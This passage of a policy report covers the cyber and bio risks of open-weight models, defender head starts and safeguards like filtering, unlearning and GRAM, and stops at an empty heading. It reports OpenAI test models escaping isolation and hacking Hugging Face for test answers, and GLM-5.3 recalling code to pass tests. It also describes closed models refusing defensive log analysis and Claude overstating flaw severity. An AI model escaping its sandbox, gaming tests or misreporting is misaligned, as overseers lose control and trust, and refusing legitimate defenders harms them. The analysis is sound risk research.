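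Anthropic sells access to a closed competitor, so it gains if customers and governments come to fear GLM-5.3. But other testers broadly support its assessment of the model's abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. This is consistent with Anthropic's comparison, since Mythos Preview came out four months before GLM-5.3. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

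The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out entire cyberattacks. It built 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover from its own failures. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

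Irregular also found that models can score well by remembering the code they are tested on, which is a reason to distrust some high scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which makes the planted changes easier to spot. Closed models do this too. Memory may also inflate results on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, where Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. It can't explain the previously unknown flaws found in Anthropic's browser test.

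### The weaker results for Kimi K3

A month before GLM-5.3, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it much less concerning. It reached some early milestones on ExploitBench but built no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest closed models averaged 20. NIST reports that in the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack path on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

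It completed the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path its designers had deliberately left open.

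The DeepLearning.AI article took Kimi K3's results as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. Anthropic's later figures for GLM-5.3 weaken that argument considerably. Comparing the two models also shows that general test scores predict this kind of risk poorly. Both scored 60 points on Artificial Analysis' general index, but GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits, while Kimi K3 failed to build any. A rule that restricted models above a certain general score, or above a certain amount of training compute, would have treated them alike.

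### What attackers have done so far

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Nathan Lambert thought the release of GLM-5.3's weights had tested such predictions. On 6 October, more than a month after that release, he wrote in Interconnects that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He argued that even an accidental release of Mythos itself would have looked more like an acceleration of existing cybercrime than a sudden jump in danger.

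Later in October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, that people began to speak of "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He was "nervous about" it but largely stood by it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive repairs. He also pointed out that an attacker needs more than a flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

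Lambert is right that disclosures aren't attacks, and his account of Black October contains no evidence that GLM-5.3 caused it. His claim about an open Mythos in April is harder to defend. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic's partners had spent months searching critical software with Mythos Preview and had found more than 10,000 flaws. September may have been relatively calm because of this head start, so it can't establish what would have happened if attackers had received the same abilities on the same day as defenders.

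The public record is also skewed toward closed models. According to Blanco, Lambert observed that documented AI-assisted attacks have usually involved closed models. Anthropic has described criminals using Claude to run much of an extortion campaign, and what it called the first espionage campaign directed by AI. Anthropic could write those reports because the requests passed through its servers. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, no company has a log to search, and investigators may find only ordinary-looking attack code. Even if half of all AI-assisted attacks used open-weight models, the published cases would still mostly involve closed ones.

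Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks this privacy matters more to criminals than a small gain in ability. In his view, most of their work depends on many moderately difficult tasks rather than a single hard one. These include keeping access to a hacked network and moving from one machine to the next, and a model that helps with all of them could change cybercrime as a whole. No provider would be watching someone who directed a team of such agents. If Saxe is right, tests of the hardest exploits measure the wrong thing, and GLM-5.2 or an earlier model may already have crossed the important threshold. Security researchers were already worried about GLM-5.2 in June, when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put its running costs at about half those of comparable closed models.

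Direct evidence that attackers use open models is beginning to appear. Axios reported in August that the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. However, an open-source agent is a program that directs a model, and that model may be closed.

AI-assisted attacks also predate GLM-5.3. Six months before its release, Bengio and colleagues reported that, according to security analyses by AI companies, malicious actors and state-linked groups were already using AI tools to help with cyber operations.

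The public evidence so far fits Lambert's forecast of an acceleration better than predictions of disaster. Black October is some evidence against his forecast, because it came within about two months of the release of GLM-5.3's weights. But the timing alone proves little, since closed models were improving over the same months. Attackers may also be able to buy resold access to closed models, which would lower the marginal risk of publishing weights. However, a developer that traces a resold account can close it, so such access may not last.

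### Biological weapons

Experience with cyberattacks is a poor guide to the risk of biological misuse. A model can run an exploit, detect that it failed and try again within minutes. Someone trying to produce a dangerous pathogen has to obtain materials, do laboratory work and notice mistakes without the help of error messages. Scientists learn much of this through practice and seldom write it down. It is unclear whether a model's advice can make up for a non-expert's lack of experience.

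Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Being unable to rule out such help is weaker than finding that the models provide it. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang).

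Open-weight models have since reached similar general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Anyone who thought the closed models of 2025 needed extra protections therefore has reason to worry about an open model, because nobody can enforce those protections on it. This inference is uncertain, because a model's general score may not match its skill in biology, just as Kimi K3's general score did not match its skill at writing exploits.

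More direct tests exist, but they measure only what a model writes. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. This was a reason to think that gpt-oss added little marginal risk. But the comparison was reassuring only because others had already released models that scored nearly as well as experts, which is an example of the drifting baseline.

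CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. The test measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the details were correct, so the result is only limited evidence of danger. A novice might waste months on a long, confident answer containing a wrong step that an expert would spot.

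A trial with people could measure more accurately how much a model helps non-experts. Researchers would give two groups of non-experts the same harmless laboratory tasks, let one group use the model and the other only the internet, and compare their success rates. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include such a trial. A trial would take much longer than a written test, because participants would need time to make and correct mistakes in the laboratory, and Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by only two weeks.

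## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing the weights of a model with strong cyber skills helps both those who protect computer systems and those who break into them. Which side gains more depends largely on how quickly defenders can act on what a model finds. This question divided the American AI industry in July 2026.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter against restricting open-weight models. The signatories included the chip maker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both mostly offer closed models.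 Anthropic did not sign.

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. But its signatories expected attackers to use advanced AI anyway, and argued that defenders therefore need models of comparable ability. They argued that if many teams have such models, they can find and fix more flaws. They compared this to open-source software, which they consider more secure because anyone can examine it.

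The comparison with open-source software is imperfect. Maintainers can fix a flaw in a program, and its users will want the fix. But if an open-weight model turns out to help attackers, they will keep using it even if the developer publishes a safer version.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition for some uses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. He added that barring American businesses from using them wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

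Amodei rejected the claim that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but they never claimed that attackers would gain less from it. Their conclusion still depends on something close to that claim, because if attackers gained more, giving both sides the same model would be a poor defence.

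Amodei wanted mandatory testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can show what a model can do to a particular browser, but they are much less useful for predicting how soon hospitals and small businesses will install the browser's next update, which matters just as much to the balance between attack and defence.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing for a stock market listing, while cheap open models threatened its margins. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain the companies' positions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that OpenAI and Google signed even though they depend on the same business model as Anthropic. They gave up little by signing, since the letter contains no request to publish weights.

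### The head start

Closed release lets a developer choose who gets a model first. The developer can give it to companies that maintain important software, so they can find and fix flaws. Some months later, an open-weight model reaches the same level, and attackers can start using it to look for the same flaws. By then, the companies should have fixed many of them. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders.

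The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new closed model can find 10,000 flaws, and defenders patch half of those that remain every two months. The share still open after t months is 0.5^(t/2). If an equally capable open-weight model appears after five months, about 1,800 flaws (18%) are still open. If it appears after three months, about 3,500 (35%) are still open. With no head start, all 10,000 are open when attackers get the model.

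| Time to patch half the remaining flaws | Still open after a five-month lag | Still open after a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3% | 13% |
| Two months | 18% | 35% |
| Six months | 56% | 71% |
| Two years | 87% | 92% |

Faster patching can make up for a shorter head start. Defenders who patch half the remaining flaws every month have fewer left after three months than defenders who patch half every two months have after five. When patching is very slow, even a long head start helps little.

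The example makes the defenders' position look better than it is in practice. People tend to fix the easy flaws first, so the rate falls over time. An attacker may need only one of the 1,800 flaws that are left. A patch also protects nobody until users install it.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic tried this approach with Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. About 50 partners received Claude Mythos Preview, and by late May they and Anthropic had found the more than 10,000 serious flaws mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

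Mozilla had already searched its Firefox browser for security flaws with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and fixed 22 in version 148. With Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 more in time for version 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. This is good evidence that early access helps a well-staffed defender. But the older model had missed most of the flaws, so defenders may have to search again with each new generation of models.

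Flaws in open-source software were harder to fix. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and it flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, using the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

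The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in his Schneier on Security post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic's defence was that the usual 90 days for fixing a reported flaw had barely begun.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that by September fewer than 10% of the 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public ledger had reached a maintainer. Excluding withdrawn and duplicate reports, maintainers had received about 2,300, of which the ledger listed 202 (9%) as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, which Garrity couldn't reconcile with the ledger. Claude also overstated how serious the flaws were. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers,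 Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but he took his figures from Anthropic's own records.

These counts appear to cover only the open-source scan, so they leave out what partners fixed in their own products. But for open-source projects, the head start was mostly wasted. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Glasswing began. By the ledger's count, about 91% of the reported flaws were still open in September, which is worse than the bottom row of the table, though some had been reported only recently.

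Z.ai also gave defenders a small head start. Axios reported that selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks before the weights came out. At the rate in the example, about 85% of the flaws would still be open after two weeks.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

Fixing software can also help attackers. The developers of an open-source program usually publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the code can see where the flaw was. Users remain exposed until the update arrives, an interval that security researchers call the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to take rare expertise and a lot of time.

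In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took about $1,000 of computing and at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12 hours. No safeguard stopped the model, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

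A criminal starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, much of it on preparation. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, all of which failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better model or better instructions might succeed.

Closed models could turn patches into exploits before open models could. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The release of GLM-5.3's weights then made the same kind of attack available to people whom Anthropic would never have approved for access.

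Published fixes also show attackers where to look for flaws, which weakens the case for giving defenders a head start. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is still slower than an attack that takes two days.

Keeping a fix private is also difficult. In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The plan in October was to distribute the fix before announcing the flaws, but the secret got out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who had decided to release fixed versions ahead of schedule, said his team had independently found one of the flaws the same night it heard something was coming.

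The Firefox study also gives the letter's signatories some support. The most recent attacks relied on a second, previously unpublished flaw. Epoch's researchers, who were not among Anthropic's partners, found it with a model that anyone can download. They reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

### When closed models turn defenders away

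A week before the letter, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face didn't know whose models were responsible until 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they were its own. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, with some of their refusals switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that this took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

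Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, the company's security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, and it wanted to use an AI model. It first tried closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the passwords and keys in the log inside the company, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

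Andrew Ng, founder of DeepLearning.AI, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the case shows how open models make cyber defence easier. He soon had his own example, which he describes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. He asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check his team's open-source program for flaws. One stopped early and the other's software tried to pass the job to a less capable model, so the team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

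These cases are good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, and that an attack can come from a closed model. They are weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, and it never took full control of a target in the Anthropic test where GLM-5.3 sometimes did. Because reading a log is easier than writing an exploit, Hugging Face got what it needed from a model that was much less useful to attackers than the one Z.ai released two months later.

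Vetted access could solve part of the problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the break-in. But a company has to arrange access before an attack, and it must still send its logs to someone else's servers. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

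Most companies would find that advice hard to follow, since few have the hardware or staff to run a model as large as GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was more optimistic. According to The Next Web, he believes systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. Defenders can share a detection method, but each still has to install it and respond to the alarms.

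Even people who disagree about the risks of open weights accept that open models help both attackers and defenders. Lambert thinks that open models are "providing balance" between attack and defence, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledged in their warning about GLM-5.3 that defenders can use it too. The balance probably changes over time. In the first months after a release, attackers can use a new ability against any unpatched system. Over several years, defenders could use the same ability to remove flaws from code before they ship it, leaving attackers fewer to find. A release could therefore weaken security at first but improve it within several years, provided that defenders do this work.

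### Why biology may be different

The letter's argument about attackers and defenders concerns cybersecurity, and Amodei's main counterexample was biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development and production.

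Software is unusually easy to repair. A developer can write a fix once, copy it for nothing and send it to millions of machines overnight. A vaccine, by contrast, has to pass trials in people, which take months because researchers must wait to see who falls ill. Factories then have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. AI might shorten the design of a vaccine to days without speeding up these later steps much.

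A head start of a few months would therefore be worth far less. If defenders needed two years to remove half of a population's vulnerability to a pathogen, 87% of it would remain after a five-month head start. Defenders would also have to know which pathogen to prepare for, while a software company can search its own code for flaws without guessing what an attacker will choose.

The comparison is less one-sided because attackers also have to do laboratory work, which may slow them too, and because some defences work against many pathogens. Governments can improve ventilation and stockpile good masks without knowing the virus, and can do so before anyone publishes a dangerous model. But neither point means that defenders benefit much from having the model's weights. Wide access could still favour attackers in biology, even if Amodei's worry about it is exaggerated and access eventually favours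 defenders in software.

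## Ways to make open-weight release safer

Giving defenders a head start helps little against a threat that takes them years to prepare for, such as a new pathogen. For such threats, it would be better if open-weight models lacked the dangerous ability. Developers can work towards this at several points, from choosing the training data to widening access in steps, but they have to finish before they publish the weights.

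### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from the enormous collection of text it is pre-trained on. If a developer removes the documents that explain something dangerous, the model is much less likely to learn it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology. They first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then classified each remaining document by whether it was about dangerous biology. Since most documents never reached this second step, it used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document with two or more listed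 words, which was 8% to 9% of the collection and included many harmless documents.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. It then tested them on fairly harmless topics related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so the researchers dropped questions that models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder version, where a model couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on general tests.

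The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text to try to teach them what they had missed. The models resisted for 10,000 steps (each a small adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards.

That is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $140 at $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training material. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

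Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it. The filtered models answered dangerous-biology questions well when the researchers gave them the summary of a paper containing the answer. A person who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so this weakness may not help a novice much. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field. The same may be true of models, which would make a filtered model a worse research assistant even with access to the whole internet. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

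OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. The company reused an older filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. One likely reason is that halving the text removes few facts completely. If ten papers describe a technique and five are removed, a model can still learn it from the five that remain.

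### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot filtered out hacking data before it released the model's weights, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. The filtered model still roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks.

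Moonshot's method differed somewhat from the one O'Brien's team had tested. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so Moonshot probably filtered only the later material. Moonshot also gave the model much more practice across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of what it learned would help with hacking even if none of the tasks involved an attack. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it will behave, run a test and try again when the test fails. Programmers want a model to do the same things when it repairs their software.

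A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few hundred documents, which a developer can find and delete without affecting much else. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge like this and fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude. Two other teams had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

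Skills are also easier to restore after filtering. A computer can automatically check whether an attack on a program worked, so a model can practise hacking thousands of times without a human teacher. Z.ai used this kind of practice to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. No equally quick check exists for laboratory procedures, so filtering is most promising for biology, where defenders also have the most to gain from it.

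### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that has already trained a model on dangerous material can try to remove what the model learned from it, which researchers call unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, adds a small number of weights and trains them so that dangerous text produces unrelated activity inside the model, while harmless text produces the same activity as before. The model is then less able to use dangerous information, even when someone supplies it in a document. Circuit breaking therefore covers the main gap in filtering, and O'Brien's team got its best results by combining the two.

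*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. The inventors of unlearning methods often report far better results, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods withstand only a few hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and its ability to write fluently.

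The usual explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge without deleting it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, and attributes this to how models are organised, which makes it hard to remove a single ability after training. O'Brien's team found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own documents could therefore restore that knowledge by accident.

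The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. They had Claude rewrite the scientific papers with errors and mixed the altered papers into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false papers often improved the filtered models' scores, and the relevant vocabulary in those papers may have helped the models guess.

None of the defences in the study, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to increase the resources an attacker needs.

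### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering training data makes a model less useful to some legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that understands viruses, so a developer that filters out virology has to train a second model for it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method for making dangerous knowledge removable after training, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. For each dangerous subject, GRAM adds a separate group of units, called a module, to every layer of the network. When the model reads a virology paper during training, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next word, but the training algorithm changes mainly the module and often leaves the general weights frozen. Knowledge of viruses therefore collects in the module, which the developer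 can delete after training.

The largest set of tests used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The researchers compared GRAM with three alternatives. One, LoRA, trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small detachable set of weights for each subject.

| Method | Full training runs for five versions of a model | Result of hostile fine-tuning |
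|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 5 | Knowledge stays mostly absent |
| LoRA added to a filtered model | 1 | About the same as filtering |
| GRAM | 1 | About the same as filtering |
| Unlearning after training | 1 | Knowledge returns almost completely |

GRAM did better than both filtering and LoRA when the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training data. A filter lets an unlabelled virology paper through, and the whole model learns from it. GRAM switches on all its modules for unlabelled text, and the virology module still absorbs much of the paper's content. Real collections contain many mislabelled documents, so this could be a significant advantage.

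A developer could publish the general part of such a model and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through an API. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Amodei named the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The developer would have to guard the modules closely, because they are small compared with the rest of the model and anyone who stole one could attach it to the published weights.

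GRAM is far from a finished product. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, while leading open-weight models have a trillion or more. As the models grew, removing the virology module made a bigger difference to how well they predicted virology text, which is encouraging, but larger models still predicted it better than smaller ones after losing the module. The researchers measured only how well models predict text, and they haven't yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, and hacking is the obvious candidate.

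### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Because users can change an open-weight model, a test of the released version can badly underestimate the danger. Before deciding whether to publish the model, a developer can instead try to make it as dangerous as possible, as an attacker would.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 problems from hacking competitions.

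OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the tests. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

The answer to both questions was no. In biology, the altered model improved considerably but still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's own tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". The altered model was generally the best open-weight model, but only by a little. In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. The model solved none of the simulated networks without hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising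 approaches.

The biology comparison was somewhat biased against gpt-oss, because OpenAI hadn't given the other open-weight models the same hostile training. This makes the conclusion about added risk more convincing. We may not be able to infer much about later models from the cybersecurity result. GLM-5.2 was a far more capable starting point, and further training by Z.ai more than doubled its score on ExploitBench. Z.ai had more resources than most attackers. But published weights remain available while training methods improve, so a worst-case test can only estimate what people could do with a model at the time.

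Thinking Machines Lab used a broader set of tests for Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it published in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's internal tests of dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful content, with prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also had early access. FAR.AI, for example, checked whether the models helped with weapons and cyberattacks, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

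### The trouble with comparing open models only with each other

Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk, an approach that lets a developer's least cautious competitor set the standard. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's test as "based on a moving target" and object that the company judged its own release without outside oversight. Within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

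Measurement error makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results are uncertain by several percentage points. If a test can't reliably separate models whose scores are less than five points apart, five developers could each publish a model that scores four points higher than the last, and each could report no clear advance. The fifth model would score 20 points higher than the one they started from. Wallace and colleagues recommend also looking at absolute risk, to keep a series of small steps from ending in a dangerous model.

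Scores can also leave out traits that make a model useful to an attacker. Two models may score equally well on questions about a dangerous subject, but one may run on cheaper hardware or be easier to fine-tune. Thinking Machines therefore calls a finding of no added capability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit.

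An absolute limit would avoid the moving baseline, but somebody has to choose it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models need stricter limits than closed ones, because developers of closed models can reduce some of the risk with filters and account bans. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which had published GLM-5.3 a few months earlier. The framework proposes judging a model's abilities together with who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could withstand an attack. The same model could then be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable once defences have improved enough.

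### Widening access in steps

Thinking Machines turns this into a rule for staged release, under which a developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. A developer might first give vetted security teams access, then offer a monitored API and fine-tuning on its own servers, and publish the weights last. Thinking Machines followed a short version of this process. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company published Inkling's weights on the day of the announcement but held back Inkling-Small's until it had finished testing. Both were available by the end of the month.

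The rule leaves the company to decide how much evidence is enough. Early access is also better at revealing accidents and unexpected uses than deliberate attacks, because a patient criminal has no reason to misuse a monitored API if the weights will be public in a few weeks.

Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights shows why the length of each stage matters. When the company announced the delay, it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It said GLM models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios. But maintainers were already struggling to fix the flaws Anthropic had reported, and two weeks was far too short for them to catch up.

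A longer delay would help defenders more but also hurt the developer more, especially if a competitor published first. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

Researchers have proposed forms of release between API access and full publication. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the complete model without the developer. But the user's computer and the developer's server would have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. How large it must be to provide real protection is an unsolved problem, according to Casper and colleagues. Another proposal is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current techniques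 can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Moonshot AI lists 2.8 trillion for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

### Following the copies

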